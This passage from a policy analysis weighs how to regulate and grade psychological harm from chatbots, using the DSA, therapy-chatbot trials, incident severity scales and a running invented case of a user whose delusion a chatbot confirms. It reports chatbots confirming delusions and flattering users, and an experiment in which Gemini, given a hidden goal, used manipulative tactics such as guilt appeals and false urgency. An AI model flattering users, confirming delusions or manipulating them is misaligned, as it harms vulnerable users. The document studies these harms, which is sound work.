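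The Act now covers a chatbot, but the extra duties have not yet started. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess systemic risks every year, including negative effects on users' physical and mental wellbeing, and reduce them. It must also undergo independent audits. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

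It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on the search function, while most people use a chat interface that may never search the web. They argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. This matters for psychological harm because a delusion is far more likely to grow in a long conversation than in a routine search. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible but expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies it to a service that works differently from an ordinary search engine.

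Even on the broadest reading, the Act requires an assessment but sets no limit on the rate of any harm. OpenAI could report that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, describe its safeguards and leave the Commission to argue whether they are adequate.

### Who sets the baseline

This view depends on data that only developers hold, though the Digital Services Act may give outsiders some access. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge its safeguards. That would help outsiders check a company's figures, but probably not quickly enough to spot a spike in harm. It would also not help users of smaller companion apps that fall below the Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU.

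Comparing companies is harder still. OpenAI counts weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", which includes distortions of a user's beliefs about reality, values or actions. It found severe forms in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations and mild forms in about one in 50 to one in 70. These figures don't show which chatbot is safer, because OpenAI counted people, Anthropic counted conversations, and their categories only partly overlap.

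Anthropic's researchers also found that disempowerment potential had become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A tolerance is meant to determine whether such a rise calls for action. Without one, each company decides for itself.

The most serious objection is that a baseline can make existing harm look acceptable. If regulators had started monitoring in October 2025, 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania would have become the normal level, and OpenAI would have had to respond only to an increase. That baseline would have included any harm the chatbot was already causing, though some of the cases may have had nothing to do with it, because people with psychosis use popular products too. Supporters can answer by combining the trigger for sudden changes with a fixed limit based on the harm itself, as British banks do for disruptions, and lowering the limit as safeguards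 improve. This is a good answer in principle, but it requires an estimate of how much harm the chatbot causes, which monitoring for changes had seemed to avoid.

Companies could also improve a rate without helping anyone. If a standard crisis message leads users to stop mentioning suicide, fewer conversations will contain warning signs. Regulators could guard against this by also tracking how often the chatbot replies badly when someone discloses a crisis. That measure depends more on the product and less on who uses it.

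### One user among 560,000

In the invented case, the user with the secret mission would probably be counted in the second or third week, once a classifier flagged their belief as a likely delusion. The total might go from 560,000 to 560,001. Nobody would contact the user or change the chatbot's replies as a result. The figures would not include the lost savings unless the company tracked financial harm. In the sixth week, the user might also be added to a separate count for suicidal thoughts, and if they died, they would drop out of both counts.

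The fourth view could still help this user indirectly. Suppose the company had released a more agreeable version of the chatbot just before the first week, and signs of psychosis had then become more common among users. Staff who noticed might withdraw the update in the third week, before the user had spent their savings. The user would then be talking to a more sceptical chatbot, though weeks of conversation about the mission could still shape its replies. But if the chatbot had behaved the same way for a year, the baseline would already include cases like this one, and a rule that responded only to changes would give the company no reason to act in any of the six weeks.

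## Fifth view: keep special thresholds few and narrow

Supporters of the fifth view would reserve special thresholds for a few clear dangers, such as a user who describes a plan to end their life, and leave the rest to existing rules. There are several arguments for this restraint, and some people who make one of them would reject the others.

### When "safety" covers too much

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. A concept creeps vertically when it expands to include milder cases and horizontally when it expands to include new kinds of cases. In the 1970s, for example, bullying meant intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It later crept vertically to include single or unintentional acts, and horizontally to include adults shunning a colleague at work.

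Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the same has happened to AI safety. They start from safety science, the basis of standards for cars and industrial equipment, where a system usually counts as safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In their account, AI safety has since spread horizontally to social injustice and human extinction, and vertically from death and severe psychological damage to mood and emotional wellbeing.

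Fearnley and Habli don't say whether this is progress, but they describe drawbacks that supporters of restraint can cite. Treating everyday distress as a harm may trivialise the worst cases, and if everything is a safety issue, engineers can no longer tell from the word what to test. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar complaint, comparing broad AI safety to a workplace safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination. Both objected to including social goals, so it isn't clear that either would oppose thresholds for mental health.

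The argument does little to undermine thresholds for grave harm, because the older definition of "safety" already included severe psychological damage and covers a suicide or a psychotic breakdown without being stretched. It works better against rules that put a bad evening and a suicide attempt in the same category. Small harms to millions of people do add up, as a supporter of the fourth view would reply, but a company could count mild and severe harm separately. Companies also can't ignore mild effects altogether, because, as Fearnley and Habli point out, an effect most people would shrug off can be serious for someone vulnerable.

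### A middle position

Fearnley and colleagues had already proposed a compromise in *Risk of What?*, which would extend safety work to psychological harm but not to systemic harms, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy. They assign systemic harms to "ethical AI", a broader field that includes safe AI.

One practical reason is that safety engineers must identify a risk before they can analyse it and judge whether it is acceptable, and testers can't find systemic harms by examining a model's outputs. Those harms develop indirectly over years and depend on politics, culture and the economy. Psychological harm is easier to study because researchers already have questionnaires for measuring distress. Fearnley and colleagues also worry, like Tasioulas and Albergotti, that a discipline responsible for every bad outcome would be overloaded.

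Their other reason is precedent. Concern about depression, self-harm and eating disorders among social media users led legislators to widen their idea of online safety. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, for example, defines harm as "physical or psychological".

To show that existing methods can be adapted, they draw a "bow-tie" diagram for abusive or dangerous chatbot output. The unwanted event is in the middle. Causes, such as poor monitoring, are on the left, with preventive measures like adversarial testing between them and the event. Consequences, including minor and major psychological harm, are on the right, with measures to limit the damage, such as a cap on each person's chatbot use.

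This compromise is sensible for a single harmful reply, but less so for slow harms. Emotional dependence across millions of users also builds up indirectly and depends on outside conditions, such as how lonely people already are, so by the paper's reasoning it might be too diffuse for safety engineers to assess. Manipulation is also hard to classify, because Fearnley and colleagues treat it as a source of psychological harm but list the erosion of "mental autonomy" among systemic harms. The proposal might therefore not cover someone whom a chatbot had manipulated into a bad decision but who felt content.

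### What adults may choose

John Stuart Mill made the autonomy argument in *On Liberty* (1859): society may restrict an adult to prevent harm to others, but not merely for the adult's own good. Adults may join strict religious orders, give their money to gurus and stay in relationships that their friends find baffling. On this argument, a romance with a chatbot deserves the same tolerance, and a company that treats strange beliefs as symptoms will sometimes be policing religion. Even *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), a paper mainly about risks, opposes preventing all such companionship and recommends better design.

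Mill did not apply the principle to children, so it gives no reason to oppose special protection for minors. He also thought a bystander may hold back someone who is about to cross an unsafe bridge without knowing about the danger. If the person knows and still wants to cross, the bystander should only warn them, unless that person is a child, delirious or too agitated to think clearly.

The argument is therefore weaker when the chatbot itself has impaired the user's judgment, because a choice based on a falsehood the chatbot kept repeating is less the user's own. But "impaired judgment" could become an excuse for overruling any stubborn user. A fairer test would be whether the transcript shows the chatbot introducing or strengthening the belief.

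Warnings are also compatible with Mill's principle. A chatbot restricts nobody by telling a user it sees no evidence of a secret mission, since adults have no right to a product that agrees with them. For competent adults, the autonomy argument is still a good reason not to cut off a conversation or contact relatives against their wishes, but it gives a chatbot little reason to play along with the user's belief.

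### Evidence that chatbots help

A broad trigger could do more harm than good if chatbots help many of the people it would catch. The largest recent trial, reported in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), had encouraging results. It randomly assigned 977 distressed university students in Israel to a therapy chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety had fallen by 0.9 points on a 21-point scale among Kai users and risen by about 1.2 points in each of the other groups. Among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57% of Kai users dropped below the cutoff, compared with 10% in group therapy and 7% on the waiting list.

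More than half of Kai's advantage on anxiety came from the other students getting worse. The comparison is still valid, because a control group shows what would have happened without the chatbot. But group therapy did no better than a waiting list on anxiety, so outperforming it was not a demanding test. The lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, according to ConsultantLive (2026). *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports similar results for 995 students, but it appears to describe the same trial.

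An earlier trial tested Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, on people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. It compared 106 people who had access for four weeks with 104 who had none. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety. Those figures don't subtract any change in the control group, but Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that users improved more than the controls.

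A smaller trial tested a general chatbot, which is what most people who discuss their troubles with AI use. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned people to a therapy app, ChatGPT or nothing for three weeks, and analysed 147 of them. On one of two depression scales, the app and ChatGPT each beat no treatment by a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or the other depression scale. The researchers excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, so the trial provides little evidence about people with psychosis.

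Pooled results are more modest. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, describes a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI tools. Depression fell by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations, but under a stricter statistical method the effect could not be distinguished from zero. The meta-analysis found no significant effect on anxiety, which makes Kai's result look unusual. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few reported much about safety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a larger effect on depression, 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies, but almost none on anxiety.

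Some trials found no benefit. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* randomised 76 patients waiting for therapy from Britain's National Health Service, and those given the chatbot Wysa changed about as much as those without it. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a similar result for new and expectant mothers over a year.

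Even less long-term evidence supports companion chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which the chatbots relieved loneliness for up to about a week, roughly as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned person worked better, although participants had briefly met that person first. Longer use may be more harmful, since *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing.

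Therapy chatbots probably give some people modest relief from depression. That relief could matter a lot to someone who has no prospect of seeing a therapist, but it is too small to excuse serious harm to other users.

### Who a broad trigger would catch

The loneliest students in the Kai trial spent about 124 minutes a week with the chatbot, roughly twice as long as the least lonely, and lonelier students also gained more. A rule that treated heavy use as a warning sign, or a cap like the one in the bow-tie diagram, would therefore have most affected the students who seemed to benefit most. The trial can't prove that the extra use caused the extra benefit, because students who felt better may have kept talking for that reason.

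Broad triggers also create work for reviewers. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a two-week pilot, 8% of participants set off an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that nobody needed outreach. This is manageable in a small pilot, but a service with 800 million weekly users would have 8 million people to review even if only 1% set off an alert. Supporters of restraint expect companies facing such a burden to monitor everyone more closely or stop their chatbots from discussing difficult subjects. Character.AI went further when it removed chat for under-18s, including any who had found it helpful.

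They can add that these costs are more certain than the harms. The blog post *The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a review of 119 papers on chatbots and mental health harm, which concluded that conceptual work on the harms was still speculative.

Supporters of the third view can reasonably reply that Kai had its own escalation system, in which software flagged signs of acute distress and licensed clinicians reviewed them. The trial is therefore evidence for a chatbot with monitoring, and does not show whether users would be as safe without it. Michael Heinz, the first author of the Therabot study, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* that no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

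The argument still holds against triggers based on heavy use alone, and against burdensome or intrusive responses to weak signs. It gives little reason for the chatbot to avoid asking a kind question, which imposes almost no burden.

### Laws that already apply

Supporters of restraint also argue that existing law covers the worst cases. In the United States, regulators and injured users can already use consumer protection and product liability law. The US Food and Drug Administration can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat an illness. Britain's Online Safety Act makes it an offence to send a message the sender knows is false with the intent to cause non-trivial psychological harm, unless the sender has a reasonable excuse. New thresholds might duplicate these rules or conflict with protections for speech, although the judge in *Garcia* was not prepared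 to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case.

These laws leave large gaps. The British offence requires a person who knows the message is false and intends harm, and there is no such person when a chatbot drifts into endorsing a delusion. Medical rules depend heavily on what the maker claims, so a company that advertises a therapy chatbot as a treatment can face strict regulation, while a general chatbot may avoid it even if far more people use it for the same purpose.

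The bigger problem is that lawsuits come after the harm. Existing law is a reasonable answer to financial harm because it can compensate a user for lost savings, but it can't compensate someone who has died. A lawsuit also gives no employee a duty to respond on the night a user describes a suicide plan. The argument from existing law is therefore the weakest of the four against thresholds for danger to life.

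### Five weeks of restraint

Under the fifth view, the invented case would call for no special action for five weeks. The user is an adult, threatens nobody and spends their own money. If they had found their mission in an obscure church, few people would expect their phone company to step in. But this chatbot, unlike a phone company, told the user that they were chosen. By the second or third week, the user's belief comes partly from the chatbot, so the autonomy argument no longer justifies leaving its replies as they are.

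If the remaining threshold covers only stated plans or intentions, the sixth-week remark about not wanting to live would not meet it. If the threshold covers any mention of suicidal thoughts, the user would get a referral, as they would under the American companion laws.

This view is most likely to help before the first week. A company that expected to pay for the damage might train its chatbot to question grand missions even if no special threshold required it. That depends on the company taking the threat of liability seriously, and because *Garcia* settled before trial, the company would have to guess how much a jury might award.

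## How severity can be graded

Even the fifth view's short list of clear dangers depends on someone judging how bad a harm is. A severity scale should make such judgments more consistent. Three kinds of scale could apply to psychological harm, and the user with the secret mission gets a very different grade on each. Researchers who collect AI incidents grade what happened to the people involved, researchers at Anthropic have graded conversations, and epidemiologists grade how much health an illness takes away.

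### Grading incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades about 1,600 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mostly on news reports. A language model reads the reports and rates each incident in all 13 categories of harm described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. Each category has five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, and "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type.

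The categories grew out of work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. An early CSET scale, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page still shows, gave each incident one overall grade. CSET's annotators recorded psychological harm in 18 of 100 incidents, but none of the scale's levels mentioned it, so they had to grade those incidents by criteria such as injuries, deaths and damage to property or civil liberties.

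CSET then moved to separate categories. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) distinguishes tangible harm, which outsiders can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they usually have to infer. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms, which include psychological harm. In one incident, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people would say the fans were disappointed, while others might see emotional distress and therefore harm. CSET chose to record other intangible harms first, partly because they were easier to assess, and left severity for later.

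Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, presented a severity scale for ten categories. The MIT team later added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. MIT FutureTech publishes the wording of a ten-category version, which has no column for psychological harm. Two of its columns show how the levels work:

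| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

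These levels combine how badly each person is harmed with how many people are harmed. One person can't suffer a Level 4 harm in either column unless they lose more than $100 million. The Columbia scale for suicidal thoughts, by contrast, measures the danger to one person. CSET's early scale was also more sensitive to individual cases, since its fourth level out of five covered incidents in which a few people died or nearly died. If a rule required one of the top two levels, a single death or near-death would therefore be enough to meet it on the old scale, while the new scale would require mass casualties.

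The language model's ratings are another source of error. The tool first summarises the reports and identifies the harms. It then rates their severity in a separate step, without the reports' commentary, because the commentary had caused mistakes. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents might have a rating one or two levels away from a human's, more often in categories that depend on interpretation. An error of one level can change whether a case reaches Level 4.

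The MIT team now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is less reassuring for psychological harm, where experts may disagree a lot. The evidence is also thin. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot with ten incidents, and the Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* says a systematic validation study is not yet complete.

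In the invented case, the financial loss would be Level 2 if the user's savings were between $10,000 and $1 million. If the levels for psychological harm parallel those for physical harm, the psychological harm would also be Level 2, because nobody has died. The user's death would raise the physical score only to Level 3.

### Stuck at Level 3

This ceiling affected two of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues scored: the psychological harm among chatbot users and the sexualised images that people made with Grok. Both reached Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none. The main harms (distress, emotional dependence and violated dignity) did not match the level descriptions. The framework's severity test requires Level 4, so both incidents passed it only as clusters of cases.

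The researchers do not give a rule for turning several Level 3 scores into a Level 4. They write that millions of images reach Level 4 or 5 in aggregate, but also that neither incident reached Level 4 in any category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. They therefore seem to have based the escalation more on their own judgment than on the scale. Their judgment was probably good, since regulators had treated the harm as severe, but another assessor with the same scores could have decided not to escalate.

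### Grading conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) graded the conversations behind Anthropic's figures on disempowerment potential. They count people as disempowered to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values or what they did afterwards, they graded only the potential for these three distortions, on a four-level scale starting at "none".

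| Distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | AI flatters the user or lets a minor error pass | AI supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | AI confirms delusions or fabricates information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment | User occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | User regularly lets the AI decide what is right or wrong | User systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 |
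| Action | User asks for advice on minor decisions | User regularly delegates some significant decisions | User hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

The 1.5 million conversations took place in one week of December 2025. A small model filtered out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000 for a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to grade.

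A response can be graded severe even if the chatbot did not manipulate anyone. Anthropic points out that users usually asked for these responses, and two of the three scales depend mainly on how much the user hands over to the chatbot. The grade also covers very different cases, such as confirming a user's self-diagnosis of a rare disease without caveat and telling a user that the government is plotting against them.

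A severity grade does not establish harm. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%, but none for value judgments. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't go back to tell it.

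To study the trend, the researchers graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential rose over time, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, such as relationships, so a shift towards those topics does not fully explain it. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, users had become more open about their problems, or different people had started leaving ratings.

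User ratings can be a misleading measure of severity. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but stayed above it when they had adopted false beliefs. Users who hold a false belief, such as that they have a secret mission, are likely to be pleased with a chatbot that confirmed it.

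To check the classifier, one person graded only 50 English conversations on seven scales, covering the three distortions and four factors that might make them more likely. The classifier matched 74% of these 350 grades exactly and came within one level on 96%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because each scale has only four levels, and a classifier that graded every conversation "mild" would come within one level of every grade except "severe". It is also unclear how often two people would have agreed, since only one graded the conversations. The initial filter removed about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have graded moderate or severe on at least one distortion, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

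This scale suits the invented case better than the MIT scale does. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of severe conversations in which Claude endorsed users' prophetic callings and mystical missions, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". The invented user's conversations might be moderate in the first week and severe by the second or third, before the savings were gone. But the classifier grades each conversation separately, so the grade would not reflect the weeks of repetition. It would also be the same for a user who dismissed the idea the next morning.

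### Grading lost health

Health researchers have a scale that does include time. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the damage diseases do worldwide, gives each condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death). To set the weights, researchers asked about 60,000 members of the public which of two imaginary people with different conditions was healthier. They then used further questions, which compared preventing illness with preventing deaths, to fit the results between 0 and 1.

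Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, give depression a weight of 0.145 if it is mild, 0.396 if moderate and 0.658 if severe. Acute schizophrenia has a weight of 0.778, the highest in the study. The basic calculation for illness is:

healthy years lost = disability weight × duration in years × number of people

For a death, researchers count the years the person could otherwise have expected to live.

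The study has no separate weight for a delusion. Acute schizophrenia is the closest match for the invented user, but its description includes hallucinations, fear and great difficulty with daily activities, so it may overstate this user's condition. At its weight of 0.778, three months of illness would mean losing 0.778 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19 healthy years. With the weight for moderate depression, the figure would be about 0.10. Neither figure includes the loss of savings or friends, because the weights measure only health. If the user died with 50 years left to live, the loss would be more than 250 times the higher figure.

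### Three ways to combine harms

An incident can involve several kinds of harm and many people, so a severity scale also needs a rule for combining them. The table below applies three possible rules to the invented user and two other invented cases. The sum rule counts one point for each level above Negligible.

| Case | Levels above Negligible | Highest level | Sum of points | Healthy years lost |
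|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with the secret mission, ill for three months | Psychological 2, financial 2, epistemic 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.19 |
| User who dies after wrong advice about a medicine | Physical 3 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| 100,000 users who each have mild depression for a month | None, if scored one user at a time | 1 | 0 | 0.145 × 1/12 × 100,000 ≈ 1,208 |

A different case ranks worst under each rule. The death is worst when cases are graded by the highest level, but the secret mission is worse than the death when they are graded by the sum. The mild depression is worse than both when they are graded by healthy years lost, and is equivalent to about 24 such deaths.

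The easiest rule to apply is to grade an incident by the highest level it reaches in any category. MIT FutureTech used this rule when it asked experts how much harm 24 AI risks might cause. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes the same five-level scale. Under this rule, lesser harms don't lower the grade of an incident that involves a death, but the grade also doesn't rise when someone loses their health, money and friends together. An incident can therefore score Level 3 in several categories and still fall short of a trigger set at Level 4.

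Adding the scores would solve that problem but create worse ones. In the first case, the sum counts the delusion twice, once as psychological harm and once as damage to the user's beliefs. Adding also treats the levels as equally spaced, which they are not. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) explains that such labels give the order of the levels but not the distance between them. For example, two losses of $100,000 are each Level 2. Adding the level numbers gives 4, the level for losses of at least $100 million, but the two losses total $200,000.

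Adding up the points would also make the trigger far too sensitive. A single Level 4 harm is worth three points, and the harm to the user with the secret mission already adds up to three. Under Gomez and colleagues' framework, a trigger set at three points would call for an international response to one person's delusion and lost savings.

Multiplying weight, duration and number of people avoids the problem of unequal steps, but the result can depend almost entirely on one uncertain input. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching records for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations in total. Six records concerned individual cases, so nearly all the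 conversations came from the other six, which included broad public statements and safety tests. Any calculation using this count would have an elevenfold range even before including the uncertainty in weight and duration.

Multiplication also allows a large number of mild harms to outweigh several deaths. That may be right when a company is deciding which product problem to fix first, since the fix could help all 100,000 people, but a suicidal user should not have to wait because of it. For an individual emergency, using the highest level is safer, provided the scale measures the danger to that person and not the number of people involved.

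### Time, recovery and vulnerability

Anthropic's list of harm factors covers much of what these scales leave out. It includes likelihood, scale, duration, causality, which people are affected, how much the technology contributed and how feasible it is to reduce the harm. Scale and duration help show how bad a harm is, while likelihood and causality concern how sure anyone can be about it. Feasibility matters when choosing a response, but a harm should not get a lower severity grade because nobody knows how to prevent it.

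Anthropic's illustrative list does not name reversibility, but OECD's *Name it to tame it* includes it among the dimensions of harm, along with the potential to recur. Reversibility is easy to confuse with duration. A person can rebuild lost savings, even if it takes ten years, whereas a suicide attempt that lasts minutes may leave a permanent injury. An escalation rule should require less evidence when harm is irreversible, because a company that waits for better evidence can correct a mistake only if the people harmed can recover.

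Gomez and colleagues make irreversibility a separate criterion, and ask whether people can contain the damage, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. A person's recovery does not clearly fit any of these. For psychological harm, a reviewer could instead ask whether the user could get back their health, money and relationships if the chatbot stopped reinforcing the belief today. In the invented case, that recovery gets harder nearly every week, even if the chatbot's replies stay much the same.

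The same researchers want severity scales to adjust for vulnerable people. They point out that the law treats sexualised images of children differently from those of adults. They also note that developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but do not use this information to grade severity. Anthropic says children, marginalised communities and people in crisis may be at higher risk.

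Disability weights can have the opposite effect. The Global Burden of Disease study combines two conditions in one person by multiplying the health that remains. Suppose someone with moderate depression also develops acute psychosis, using the weight for acute schizophrenia:

combined weight = 1 − (1 − 0.396) × (1 − 0.778) ≈ 0.87

The psychosis adds only about 0.47, compared with 0.78 for someone who was previously well. A company that relied on this calculation would count harm to a person who was already ill as less serious.

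Graders can resolve much of the conflict over whether vulnerability should raise a grade by treating danger and outcome separately. Before harm occurs, a user's history of psychosis makes a bad result more likely and should raise the grade. After harm occurs, a worse breakdown already gets a higher grade, so raising it again for vulnerability would count the same fact twice. Children are a partial exception, because exploiting a child can be a more serious wrong even when the measurable damage is the same.

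Sharma and colleagues make this separation possible by grading vulnerability on its own scale. They found severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and distortion potential was more common when vulnerability was higher. In the invented case, the remark about not wanting to live would probably raise the vulnerability grade to severe, even if the chatbot's answer that night was faultless. A reviewer who saw both grades could tell that the user needed help, whether or not the chatbot had done anything wrong.

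### Whose values set the levels

Any scale that grades harms as different as a death, a delusion and a lost fortune is open to the objection that its levels depend on moral judgments but look like measurements. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this about their own framework, and add that such thresholds favour harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage, over harms that are diffuse or fall mainly on marginalised groups.

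If harms at the same level of the MIT scale are equally severe, the scale implicitly puts a dollar value on a death. Level 3 starts at one death or a loss of $1 million, and Level 4 starts at roughly 100 deaths or $100 million, so at both points a death counts as much as a $1 million loss. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which lowers the value to $100,000 per death. The limits in California's SB 53, 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion, imply a value of $20 million for each death or serious injury.

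Mylius says explicitly that the levels are not equivalent across categories. But a rule that escalates any case at Level 4, whatever the category, treats them as equivalent, though probably nobody intended this.

Defenders of severity scales reply that teams end up ranking harms even without a scale. A team with a hundred reports and time to investigate ten will choose somehow, perhaps by press coverage or by which family has a lawyer. The history of the CSET categories supports this reply. CSET set psychological harm aside partly because other intangible harms were easier to assess, and the ten-category scale carried over the omission. When Giudici and colleagues analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker to help set priorities, their data had no column for psychological harm, so it could not appear among the priorities.

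The reply is a convincing defence of grading, but it does not justify reducing every harm to a single number. A company could publish separate grades for danger to life, lasting illness and financial loss, and set a trigger for each. It would still have to decide how much financial loss deserves the same response as a given illness, but outsiders could see that decision and challenge it, which can lead to changes. For example, early versions of the Global Burden of Disease study counted a year of life in young adulthood as worth more than one in childhood or old age. The researchers dropped this weighting in the 2010 edition after critics objected.

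## How far AI systems can change beliefs and behaviour

A severity scale describes how bad a harm is once someone has suffered it. A capability threshold for manipulation also requires the developer to estimate, before anyone uses a model, how many people it could lead into harm. Most of the evidence for such estimates comes from experiments in which people talk with a model instructed to change their minds. These experiments leave little doubt that current models can persuade people, but they provide much less evidence about severe harm.

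### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues' study of Gemini 3 Pro comes closest to an actual threshold. It had 3,749 participants in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. The study compared one-sided information cards with two versions of the model. Both versions had a hidden goal, but only one was instructed to manipulate. Participants rated a view or preference from 0 to 100 before and after reading the cards or exchanging at least five rounds of messages with the model.

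In the policy experiments, participants considered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

The researchers counted a belief as changed if someone switched sides or moved at least halfway from their starting point to the extreme on their own side. They also gave participants two chances to act. The first was free, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. In the second, participants could donate a small bonus to a campaign group, invest it, or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned only afterwards that the groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

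These percentages come from the study's raw counts. The figures for switching sides include only people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Outcome | Information cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated some of the bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
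| Finance: invested some of the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up some of the bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model did best in finance, where it changed both what participants believed and how they used real money. The differences in donations and supplement trials were small enough to be due to chance. In health, the model did no better than the cards unless it was told to manipulate. The cards imitated customer reviews, which may have been unusually convincing, and participants found the model repetitive on this subject.

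These figures all measure efficacy (whether the influence worked). To measure propensity, or how often the model used manipulative tactics, the researchers used another model to search the policy conversations for eight such tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and making users doubt their own perception. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it was not. Yet this large difference had no significant effect on any policy outcome. Across the three subjects, the instruction to manipulate made a significant difference in only three of 12 comparisons, two of them in health.

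Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that included these appeals, and more likely to change them when the model maligned another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade the participant.

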